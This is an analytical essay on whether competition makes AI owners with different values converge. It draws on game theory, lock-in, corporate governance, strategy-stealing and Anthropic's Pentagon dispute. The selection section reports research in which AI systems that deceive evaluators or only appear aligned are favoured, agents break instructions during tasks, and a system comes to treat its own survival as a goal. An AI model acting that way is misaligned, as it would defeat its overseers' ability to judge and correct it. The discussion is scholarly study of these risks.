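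### Cycles with no best strategy

In some contests, every strategy loses to another. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively (1996) described such a loop among Californian lizards in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*. Aggressive orange-throated males take mates from blue-throated males, yellow-throated males sneak into the large territories of orange males, and blue males guard their mates well enough to keep yellow males out. Over six years, each colour became common and then gave way to the one that beats it.

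Benjamin Kerr and colleagues built a bacterial version in 2002 with three strains of *E. coli*. One produced colicin, a poison that kills related bacteria, another was sensitive to colicin, and the third was resistant. The producer killed the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, because resistance alters proteins the cell also needs to take in food. The resistant strain outgrew the producer, because carrying the genes for the poison slows growth.

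On plates where cells stayed near their neighbours, all three strains survived the week-long experiment, about 66 generations. Each strain's patches spread into those of one competitor and lost ground to the other. In shaken flasks, only the resistant strain remained. Simulations suggest that the poisoners reached sensitive cells everywhere and wiped them out, and that the resistant strain then displaced the poisoners because the only strain that could outgrow it was gone. Scrambling the plates every day had the same effect as shaking, so coexistence depended on local contact rather than on the solid surface. Kerr's team stopped the experiment after only a week because sensitive cells were giving rise to new resistant ones. If resistance had slowed these mutants' growth less than it slowed the original resistant strain's, coexistence might have ended on the plates too.

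In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the same point about competition between value systems. He doubts that there is a single measure of competitiveness, since "the competitive landscape has loops" in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In his example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. That example shows that the winner depends on where they compete, which is a different obstacle to ranking strategies than a loop.

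Cyberattacks might create a loop among owners. An owner who attacks rivals could ruin one who spends nothing on security, a well-defended owner could outgrow the attacker, and the undefended owner could outgrow the defended one as long as nobody attacked. If owners dealt mainly with their neighbours, all three strategies could persist. AI services sold worldwide are closer to the shaken flask, where the surviving strain was not the one that grew fastest when left alone.

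### How an early lead locks in

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur analysed strategies that yield greater benefits as they spread. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time and make a permanent choice. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, but chance determines the order in which they arrive. Each technology becomes more useful with every adopter, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because more people can exchange files.

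Suppose an adopter gets 10 from the technology it prefers and 7.5 from the other, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of the technology it chooses. One possible run follows.

| Arrival | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
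| 6 | A | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |

The eighth adopter prefers B but chooses A, because A's lead of 3 outweighs the adopter's preference of 2.5 for B. Every later adopter faces a larger lead, so nobody chooses B again. If two adopters who preferred B had happened to arrive first, B could have won.

Until one technology leads by 3 adopters, the lead goes up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. One of them always reaches that lead eventually, after nine adopters on average. A and B have equal chances at the start. A lead of one adopter raises A's chance of winning to two thirds, and a lead of two raises it to five sixths. Without the bonus that earlier adopters add, each person would follow their own taste, and the shares would settle at about half each.

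Arthur also showed that the winner may be the worse technology. Suppose A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each of its adopters, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each of its own. Everyone chooses A at first. After 40 adopters, A is worth 14, but B would have been worth 16 if those 40 people had chosen it. A newcomer would still get only 4 from B, so people keep choosing A.

In this model, increasing returns lead everyone in a market to the same choice. Differences last between markets that locked in separately, or between owners whose returns depend on their own experience. If two rival owners start with different kinds of AI system, and each trains its staff and writes its software around its own, each gets more out of its system every year.

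### The dispute over the keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The layout dates from the 1870s, when designers were trying to stop the metal arms of early typewriters from jamming. Later machines no longer needed it, but by then typists had learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines, and new typists learned the layout that offices used. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s, although David cites US Navy experiments in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

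In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that the Navy's report had measured its two groups of typists in different ways, and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in the tests. In a 1956 study for the US government, typists switching to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then received further training, the QWERTY group improved more. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had beaten many other keyboards in a competitive market, with public typing contests.

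Their reply greatly weakens the claim that the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard. It shows that any loss from using QWERTY is too small to justify retraining, though not that QWERTY is the best layout. It is also consistent with Arthur's model, in which the winner can be as good as the loser and still have won by luck. French and German keyboards arrange a few letters differently, and those layouts have lasted just as long without any obvious disadvantage to typists.

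### Corporate law on paper and in practice

Institutions are a harder test of convergence than keyboards, because the people who benefit from an old arrangement may have the power to keep it. In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that the developed world was converging on the view that managers should serve the long-term interests of shareholders, while contracts and regulation should protect everyone else. They thought the case for rival models, which gave managers, workers or the state more influence, had failed. They expected companies that followed the shareholder model to raise money more cheaply and drop failing projects sooner, and they expected the law to move toward that model too.

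Lucian Bebchuk and Mark Roe had already given reasons to doubt convergence in *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance* (1999). Companies and their advisers adapt to the system they have, so the best choice for a country may depend on its past. A controlling owner may also block a change that would make the company more valuable. Suppose a company is worth 100, including 20 in private benefits for an owner with half the shares. That owner has the 20 plus half of the remaining 80, or 60. If selling the controlling stake to many small investors would raise the company's value to 110 but end the private benefits, the owner's half would fetch only 55. The owner therefore keeps control, even though selling would make the company worth 10 more. Bebchuk and Roe add that such owners can use their wealth to lobby for laws that protect their position.

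Later evidence suggests that corporate governance rules have converged more than companies' practices and ownership. *Disappearing Paradigms in Shareholder Protection* (Dionysia Katelouzou and Mathias Siems, 2015) coded the laws of 30 countries from 1990 to 2013 and found that legal protection of shareholders had generally become stronger. But *Globalization and Similarities in Corporate Governance* (Tarun Khanna, Joe Kogan and Krishna Palepu, 2006) found that countries with close economic ties had similar standards on paper, with little sign that companies had put them into practice. *Owners of the World's Listed Companies* (OECD, 2019) found that dispersed ownership, common in the United States, had not become the norm, since the three largest shareholders together held more than half the shares in about half of the companies it covered.

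Companies' public statements can also diverge while their practice stays the same. In 2019 the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a declaration that they would serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign. Only one of the 48 that replied said its board had. A company is unlikely to change its purpose without asking its board, so most of the signatories probably did not expect to change much. The charters and declarations of AI owners could therefore make them look either more alike or more different than they are.

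### Harmless differences and traps

Germany provides an unusually clear case of a lasting difference between companies that did little harm. Its law had required stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. In August 1994 the government dropped this rule for smaller corporations founded from then on, but older ones still had to follow it. As a result, companies founded just before and just after the change had different boards. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) found that the companies with workers on the board built up more capital, and that the rule had no clear effect on profitability. Competition was therefore unlikely to drive either kind of company out of business.

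Two strategies can also last without harm when each owner would do worse by moving into the other's business, as with L and S. Whether this holds depends on the rival and the surroundings. For example, an owner that relies on second-hand chips has no reason to change strategy while it can get them, but could fail within a year if its supplier started melting them down.

An owner is trapped when a better strategy exists but the owner cannot switch to it. Suppose an owner's old system yields 8 percent a year and a new one would yield 10 percent, but switching costs 15 percent of the owner's wealth. The switch pays for itself in about nine years, so a patient owner with enough reserves will make it. An owner that would go bankrupt after losing 15 percent can't, and managers whose jobs depend on the old system may refuse. A newcomer can start with the new system and avoid the switching cost.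 If both reinvest everything, the newcomer's wealth grows 2.5 times as much as the trapped owner's over 50 years.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued in later work that serious traps should be rare, because anyone who can see a way out can profit from it. The maker of a better keyboard could lend it to offices and pay for the retraining. Escape is easiest when one owner can switch alone. It is harder when the new system is profitable only if everyone switches together, when entering the market costs tens of billions of dollars, or when established companies help write the rules, as Bebchuk and Roe describe. An inferior strategy can then survive for a long time. If every owner is stuck with it, they all grow more slowly and none loses share. A trapped owner is in danger from a rival that started later or elsewhere and so never adopted the old system.

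## Whether owners with different values can follow the same plan

An owner's values, as well as the cost of switching, could keep it from adopting a better strategy. A charity and a casino company want different things, yet either could buy the same factories, run them the same way and decide later what to do with the profits. If every good plan works like this, competition can make owners' strategies identical without changing their values, and no owner loses share because of what it wants. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines this idea and lists eleven ways it could fail.

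### The argument from symmetry

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* supplied the mathematical basis. In these games, players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose one of 100 players has a plan for getting more than an equal share, and the other 99 know the plan. If they each follow it independently, all 100 players have the same expected share, which must be 1 percent.

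In general, a group with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least that fraction of the total. The group splits into k − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing side, and every team copies the opponents. The opponents are then one of k equal teams, so they can expect at most 1/k of the total. The copiers don't need to know which resources will turn out to be valuable, because they benefit from whatever their opponents know.

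A majority can still end up with a smaller share of the money than its share of the players, as a reader noted in the comments on Taylor's post. Suppose five players each have a dollar and choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the other colour split the money. Two of the players are allies and choose different colours. The other three do best if they split two to one, but they still end up with only 2.50 dollars in total, the same as the two allies. Two of the three have in effect copied the allies, and the third has no partner and loses a dollar.

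An owner with only a third of the wealth has less protection, because the other two can combine against it. In another of Taylor's games, each player names a number, and those who named the most popular number split the prize. If two owners secretly agree on a random number from 1 to 100, the third can't copy their plan without knowing the number. It has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing it, so its expected share is a third of one percent. Even a known plan may be hard to transfer. A plan for mining lithium in Chile is of little use to an owner with land in Norway until somebody works out the Norwegian equivalent, and Taylor left open how to do this in general.

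Christiano extended the argument from games to the long-run future. He had in mind a world where people control 99 percent of resources and AI that does not share their aims controls the rest. He assumed that for any plan this AI could use, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous plan that gains them about as much flexible influence, which they can later use for almost any purpose. For competing owners, the argument has four premises:

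1. Long-run influence depends mainly on flexible resources, such as money, energy and computing power.
2. For every plan by which one owner gains such resources, an equally rich owner has an analogous plan that gains about as much.
3. Each owner's AI can find that plan and will carry it out faithfully.
4. Each owner is willing to put off using its gains for as long as using them would weaken its position.

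If all four are true, the owners can compete in the same way, keep roughly the shares they started with, and differ only in how they finally use them. Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true and says there is no clean argument for it, but he treats it as a good enough approximation to start from before looking for exceptions.

### Whether most goals call for the same means

Even if all owners could follow the same plan, they might not want to. But Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, including survival, resources and better technology. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. For example, an agent must stay switched on to make paperclips or cure diseases, and money helps with both.

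In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that a means can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The objection applies to the refusing owner, which would welcome the profits from weapons but doesn't want to sell them.

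Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the claim on an imaginary AI with random desires. The AI gives each possible outcome a random score and chooses the act with the highest expected score. Between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would gain it resources. With three or more acts, it slightly favours those that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others are each a coin toss between two outcomes. If all five scores come from the same bell curve, the AI chooses the certain act about 37 percent of the time and each gamble about 32 percent. A gamble's expected score is the average of two scores, so it is less likely to be extreme, and the certain act is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst.

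Gallow's AI also tends to preserve its desires and to favour acts that allow more choices later. If it can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days, it takes the first only if that is its favourite, so it waits 80 percent of the time. Favouring later choices can also lead it to risk its survival. In one of Gallow's games, the AI can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. All else equal, an AI with random desires will usually play, because playing allows more possible plans. Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources.

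Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. If one option lets an agent do everything another option would and more, an agent with random goals will tend to prefer it. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so the better choice depends on the goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another kind lets it raise any one outcome's probability to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first kind, which guarantees success instead of giving it a five-sixths chance. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a one-half chance of success instead of one-third.

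Owners can differ in the same way. One that mainly wants to avoid ruin would put its resources into security, while one with a single great ambition would risk them to achieve it. Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour better when near-absolute power is within reach, since such power would serve almost any goal. It may predict little in a world of many powers, where seeking more power is risky and uses up resources. Three evenly matched owners might therefore behave quite differently until one had a chance to dominate the others.

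These results weaken predictions about an agent whose goals are unknown, but the owners' goals are not random. An owner that wants as many hospitals as possible in the distant future has an obvious reason to gather resources first. Doing so would waste time for an owner with a small, immediate goal, such as the AI in Gallow's example that wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Owners with large, distant goals would therefore tend to outcompete the others and control the future, even if most owners had small goals.

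### Plans that cannot be copied

Most of the exceptions on Christiano's list arise because some goals are easier to serve than others, because people are vulnerable, because some owners can make threats and take risks that others can't, or because owners also want things now.

The exception that worries Christiano most is AI that people cannot align with their own goals. If capable AI always pursued paperclips, only someone who wanted paperclips could safely build it. Intent alignment removes this problem, but institutions can have a similar one. A company that aims for clicks can count them every day, but one that aims to improve its users' lives can't easily tell whether its staff are succeeding. Simple goals may also make alliances easier. Two owners who each want to maximize some quantity can agree on a weighted sum of the two and run one business together. Owners who haven't decided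 what they want would have to agree on how to govern their joint property.

People are a liability because a loyal AI has to keep its owner alive and free from manipulation. A rival that doesn't need people could threaten to release a plague, or change what the AI does by persuading its owner to want something else. An owner could hide from such influence, but few people would want to live that way. Some ideas may also be easier to spread than others, which would give their supporters a method that nobody else could copy. But machines can also be more vulnerable than people, since they depend on complicated infrastructure that people could survive without.

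Taylor's theorem does not cover threats to destroy what the players are competing for, because the total in Taylor's games is fixed. Suppose 99 percent of agents share one set of values, and the other 1 percent threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this threat, because carrying it out would destroy nearly everything the majority wants. An owner who cares little about disaster can also take profitable risks that others avoid. Even without threats, a small owner can benefit from a larger one's caution. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 million dollars and prevents 2 million dollars of expected losses, which would fall on owners in proportion to their wealth. An owner with 60 percent of all wealth avoids 1.2 million dollars of expected losses, so it will pay for the measure. An owner with 20 percent avoids 400,000 dollars of expected losses without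 paying anything.

Finally, people want more than influence over the distant future. If AI with its own goals holds 1 percent of resources and saves everything, while people hold 99 percent and save only a tenth, the AI ends up with about 9 percent of what remains. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss for people, which a majority could recover by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied in the comments on Christiano's post that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of what they would value in the future. The loss would also recur if owners kept spending part of their wealth every year.

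The two remaining exceptions are changes in values between generations and the possibility that much of our influence comes through simulations of civilizations like ours. Christiano thinks simulations could make the best strategies very strange, but sees no particular reason they would prevent copying.

### Leaving the competition to AI

If the four premises are roughly true, an owner doesn't need to know what it wants before it starts competing. Its AI can earn money and defend its property while the owner spends decades thinking. Christiano calls this decoupling deliberation from competition. Owners could instead all stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt any fighting and every investment that might give one of them an advantage later.

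Wei Dai doubts that an AI can follow its owner's wishes and still compete at full strength. Owners make mistakes, and an AI that defers to them will do worse than a rival's AI that just pursues its goal. The winning strategy may also be too subtle for a person to understand or approve. Christiano answers that the owner should give a broad instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence and keep it under the owner's control. This wouldn't tie the AI to the owner's business judgment the way "Start a car company" would. That answers the objection about business mistakes, but the owner then has to trust a plan it can't check, and an owner with moral limits has more to check.

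Owners also cannot completely separate their thinking from the competition. They learn from talking to other people, but those people may be trying to manipulate them. Owners who delay can also miss the chance to make a fair bargain. At the start, when none of the three owners knows who will be richest, they might all promise to respect one another's aims. Once one owner is far ahead, that owner has much less reason to agree. Christiano also worries that decoupling would protect foolish owners. Competition normally takes resources away from people who reason badly, but an owner with a capable AI could stay rich even after reaching absurd conclusions.

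### Rivals that want only expansion

Most of Christiano's exceptions concern how well an owner can pursue its goals. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks whether the goals themselves can put an owner at a disadvantage, even if every owner has perfectly obedient AI. His main example is a value system whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which he calls "locust-like".

An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants happiness can behave identically until the last step, because both need resources left at the end. An agent that values only expansion has no such need, and Carlsmith imagines it burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. The other two wouldn't do this, because they want to use the galaxy. But on a journey of 1,000 years, being 1 percent faster means arriving about ten years earlier, which could matter a great deal if whoever arrives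 first keeps everything.

Wasteful races are easier to stop when every competitor sees the waste as a loss. Suppose two owners are dividing territory worth 100, and each uses up 20 trying to get ahead of the other. Neither gains an advantage, so they split the territory evenly and each ends up with 30. If both went slowly, each would keep 50. Both therefore want an agreement to go slowly, and the only difficulty is making sure that neither cheats. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help with this.

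An expansion-only rival doesn't want the agreement, because it aims to burn resources quickly and would only lose by going slowly. The same applies to an arms race with a rival that enjoys building weapons. But if the rival cared about how much territory it eventually held, and not about how fast it consumed resources, it would also lose from waste and might accept a border.

Carlsmith gives several less exotic reasons why an owner might be unable to copy a rival. The owner may have rules against certain means, such as lying or stealing. It may also be willing to use a method but count the harm it causes as a loss. For example, an owner would reject a plan that used forced labour to gain 10 percent more resources if it thought the suffering outweighed anything it could do with the extra resources. An owner that stops to ask whether its plan is cruel may also lose to one that never asks, even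 if the second owner would have been horrified by the answer. And an owner that wants to protect frail human beings has to defend them, while its rival may have nothing comparable to protect.

It isn't clear how often cruel or dishonest plans are the most competitive. Free societies have done well for roughly the past century, which might suggest that decent behaviour is competitive. Carlsmith thinks a hundred years is too short to test all the possible political strategies, particularly those that would depend on future technology.

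His remedy is to prevent expansion-only agents from arising, or to keep them from becoming powerful. Christiano similarly notes that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority without having to outcompete it. But doing this reliably might require limits on reproduction, space travel and military power everywhere. Carlsmith fears that whoever enforced the limits could become a tyrant or halt progress. He still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of such control.

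A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks this overstates the danger. If defence is much easier than attack in space, owners can hold their territory using few resources, however aggressive their neighbours are. The commenter thinks defence is about 80 percent likely to have this advantage, and that leaving expansion-only agents alone would therefore lose only about a fifth of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about how wars in space would go. The commenter concedes that a race to launch the first probes could put more reflective owners at a disadvantage. Easy defence would also protect any territory that a faster rival reached first.

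Even on Earth, an advantage for defenders may protect the welfare owner only temporarily. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's wealth to win. At the original growth rates, the growth owner would be three times as rich as the welfare owner after about 40 years. The welfare owner would be safe until then, but would need allies or faster growth afterwards.

### What copying costs the three owners

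The growth owner has no reason to copy anyone, since it already follows the fastest plan. It wants only to grow, which makes it a mild version of Carlsmith's expansion-only agent. The other two owners could not persuade it to agree to slower growth for everyone, but they might persuade it to avoid a war that would shrink its wealth.

The welfare owner can copy the growth owner exactly if it is willing to wait. After 200 years of saving, it would be about 250 times as rich as if it had spent 3 percentage points of growth every year. It loses nothing by copying if it values a hospital in 2226 as much as one today. But waiting won't work if it wants to help people who are ill now, because they will die before it starts to spend. An owner with both aims could save most of its income and build a few hospitals in the meantime, which would slow its growth modestly.

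Waiting doesn't help an owner that refuses to sell weapons, because its values restrict how it earns money, not when it spends it. It could break its rule for 200 years and then give the profits to peace campaigns, but if it thinks selling weapons is wrong in itself, the donations would not undo the wrong. It can copy the fastest grower without giving up anything it values only if some permitted business pays equally well, or if it refused to sell weapons only to attract customers.

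Of the two owners, only the welfare owner fits the strategy-stealing argument without qualification, and only if infinitely patient. The argument works well when owners differ in what they want to buy at the end, but badly when they differ in what they are willing to do before then.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates what a company can lose by refusing some business. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and months of negotiations failed.

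On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026). The Pentagon issued the label in March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

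In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. In Washington, a federal appeals court voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and considered the Pentagon's decision reasonable.

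The government argues that limits built into a model could endanger soldiers. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Trump and Hegseth also accused Anthropic of risking American lives for ideological reasons. Anthropic denies this and argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of citizens violates their fundamental rights.

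Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for using a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

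Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The figure is the plaintiff's own, but if it is even roughly right, the refusal cost many times the value of the original contract. In the example of the three owners, the refusing owner loses only the profits from the business it turns down. Here a powerful customer also punished the refusal and tried to keep other customers away. A rival willing to accept every lawful use would have avoided both losses. But Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public when the appeals court ruled, so these losses had not driven it out of the competition.

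Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons may not last as long as its limit on surveillance. The company opposes autonomous weapons at least partly because today's AI is unreliable, so it could accept them without contradicting that reason once the technology improved. More reliable AI would not remove its objection to surveillance, and might make the surveillance more effective.

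## Whether values survive the competition

The welfare owner can keep pace with the growth owner by saving everything for 200 years and building its hospitals afterwards. The plan works only if whoever controls the money in 2226 still wants hospitals. By then the owner may have changed its leadership many times, and its AI systems may have designed dozens of generations of successors.

### The cost of faithful successors

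Some values help an owner compete. An owner that enjoys hard work will tend to outgrow one that prefers leisure. But the second owner can work just as hard now and rest later, which is the strategy-stealing argument again. If every owner could do this, competition would stop favouring some values over others.

That response assumes that owners can pass on their values without falling behind competitors. An owner that wants hospitals has to check that each new AI system will pursue them and that each new director agrees. It may have to delay a powerful design until it understands it, or limit the number of copies it releases. An owner that wants its successors to be rich, whatever they do with the money, can skip these steps. Competition may therefore still favour some values, especially those that owners needn't pass on exactly.

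Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. Three owners start with equal wealth, and each generation of their AI designs the next. Without checks, each generation has a 5 percent chance of losing the owner's values for good. Light checking costs 1 percent of the owner's wealth per generation and cuts the risk to 1 percent. Complete checking costs 5 percent per generation and removes the risk. The table shows each owner's wealth after 50 generations relative to that of the owner who never checks.

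| Checking | Wealth | Chance that the values survive | Expected wealth still serving them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8% | 0.08 |
| Light | 0.61 | 61% | 0.37 |
| Complete | 0.08 | 100% | 0.08 |

Light checking serves the original values best, and complete checking does no better than none. On average, 69 percent of the three owners' wealth ends up serving values its owner didn't start with. But an owner that cares only about having rich successors loses nothing by skipping the checks, and its successors hold 59 percent of the total.

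Competition doesn't reward complete carelessness either, because an owner whose successors change at random will have few successors like itself. It should favour more drift when owners are racing for unclaimed territory or trying out an unfamiliar kind of AI, because speed is valuable then and checking is difficult. Once they have divided the territory and understand the designs, they gain less by checking less carefully. Careless expansion can also preserve part of what an owner values. Britain lost its American colonies, but they carried its language and much of its law across a continent.

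The table probably overstates what checking costs large owners. One check of a new model covers every copy of it, so the cost may not grow with the owner's wealth. A check that costs 1 billion dollars takes 5 percent from an owner with 20 billion but 0.1 percent from an owner with a trillion. At 0.1 percent per generation, complete checking would leave an owner with 95 percent of its relative wealth after 50 generations. Whether an owner can afford to keep its values could then depend on whether it gained an early lead.

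Values and competition could interact in three broad ways as AI develops. A single AI system might improve itself far ahead of all others while keeping its goals, leaving no competitors to put pressure on those goals. Many systems might advance together and design successors that share their values exactly, so that the initial range of values persists. Or successors might never share their predecessors' values exactly, and values would keep changing through inheritance, chance and competition.

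Even endless competition need not lead to one set of values. Most of an owner's environment is other owners, and several arrangements among them can each be stable once established, as with technologies that have increasing returns. Animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years and still have body plans from the Cambrian. An owner's distant successors might likewise resemble it in many ways, though nobody could predict which of its values would last.

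### Selection among AI systems

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines a related disadvantage. In its model, AI systems reproduce when people or other systems copy them, and some use part of their resources to help people. If helping slows reproduction by 5 percent per generation, and people treat helpful and selfish systems alike, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting level after 50 generations.

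Helping can pay for itself if people reward it. Lo and Zhao assume that systems of the same type share software, so a failure sometimes hits all of them at once, and people choose which ones to restore. Let *p* be the chance of such a failure in each generation, *c* the cost of helping and *f* the fraction of the time that a type helps. If people restore only systems that have helped, the part of long-run growth that depends on *f* is

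(1 − p) log(1 − cf) + p log f

This is highest when *f* = p/c. If *p* is 5 percent and *c* is 10 percent, selection favours a type that helps half the time. As with the Kelly rule, that type gives up some growth in good times to avoid ruin in bad ones. But helping is an advantage only while the systems need people, and in this example the advantage disappears once systems can restore themselves about 53 percent as well as people can.

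People could also limit how often selfish systems reproduce. Suppose helping reduces a system's offspring by 10 percent, pretending to help reduces them by 15 percent, and evaluators misjudge a tenth of the systems that don't pretend. If a system judged selfish loses 10 percent of its offspring, selfish systems still do best. If it loses 30 percent, helpers do best. At 90 percent, pretenders do best, because helpers misjudged as selfish lose so many offspring. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, similarly finds that if deceiving evaluators adds to a system's success, selection favours deception along with ability. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) also warns that imperfect tests favour models that only appear aligned. An owner relying on such tests could believe for a long time that its values had survived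 when they had not.

Losses can also be so slow that a test over a few generations might miss them. In three of Lo and Zhao's simulated cases, the average system still helped at least 87 percent of the time 50 generations after controls ended, but the long-run levels were 20 to 48 percent. Getting close to those levels typically took 600 to 2,200 generations, or 150 to 550 years at four generations a year. Lo and Zhao treat their results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

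Experiments on real systems have covered far fewer generations than that. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that formal results on keeping goals through self-modification apply to idealized agents, while experiments have found shifts in alignment over short sequences of updates. The effect of longer sequences is unknown.

Drift can also occur within a single task. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values. The agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but were reluctant to abandon either when instructed to. Violations tended to become more frequent as a task went on. These experiments are weak evidence about drift across successive generations, but they suggest that drift can favour some values over others. If rival owners bought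 AI from the same supplier, its models could shift all the owners towards the same values, even if those values brought no competitive advantage.

### When means become ends

An owner's values could change even if its AI stayed perfectly obedient. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys and often come to want it for itself. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described officials who begin by following rules for a purpose and end up treating the rules as the purpose. The welfare owner could lose its commitment to hospitals in the same way, without anyone deciding to abandon it. It would hire people who were good at investing, promote those who earned the highest returns and review its growth every quarter, while the hospitals existed only in its charter.

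*Existential Indifference* (2026), a speculative paper on AI design, describes a similar change in machines. A capable system might pursue its own survival as a means so consistently that survival functions as a goal in itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats AI wanting power as less of a concern. It argues that humans desire dominance because their ancestors competed for resources, whereas people select AI for being useful and pleasing. An obedient system might therefore flatter its owner's existing wishes rather than push the owner towards growth. This argument is less reassuring if owners choose their AI systems by how much wealth those systems gain.

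The history of two monastic orders fits the idea that growth can undermine a purpose. Monks who wanted to live by their own labour founded the Cistercian order in 1098 and refused income from rents and tithes. Their farms were so successful that the order had more than 500 houses by about 1200, and by then many of them accepted the income the founders had refused. The Carthusians, founded in 1084, kept their strict rule, and admirers said the order never needed reform because it had never become corrupt. But it had only a few dozen houses when the Cistercians had 500. The comparison doesn't prove that strictness held the Carthusians back, since few people would have wanted their solitary life anyway.

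It can be hard to tell whether an institution has changed its purpose or found a new way to serve it. In 1938, Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes to fight polio. After a vaccine succeeded in 1955, the charity turned to birth defects instead of closing. Perhaps its own survival had become the goal, or perhaps its supporters had always cared about children's health in general. Similarly, if the welfare owner decided in 2226 to save for another century, it could say the savings would pay for more hospitals.

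Some purposes do last. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and the foundation later inherited his brewery. It still controls the company and still pays for research. In 2007 it dropped the requirement in its charter to own a majority of the shares, but kept the requirement to hold a majority of the votes, which let the company raise money to expand. Paying for science all along may have helped the purpose last, because it kept people who cared about science in the organization. The welfare owner's plan to spend nothing for 200 years would lack that protection.

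Foundations can also drift from their founders' values without any pressure to grow. Henry Ford II resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that its work hardly acknowledged the capitalism that had paid for it. Cases like these show that values can survive or change over a century, but not how often either happens, partly because institutions that lost their purpose and then closed are easy to forget.

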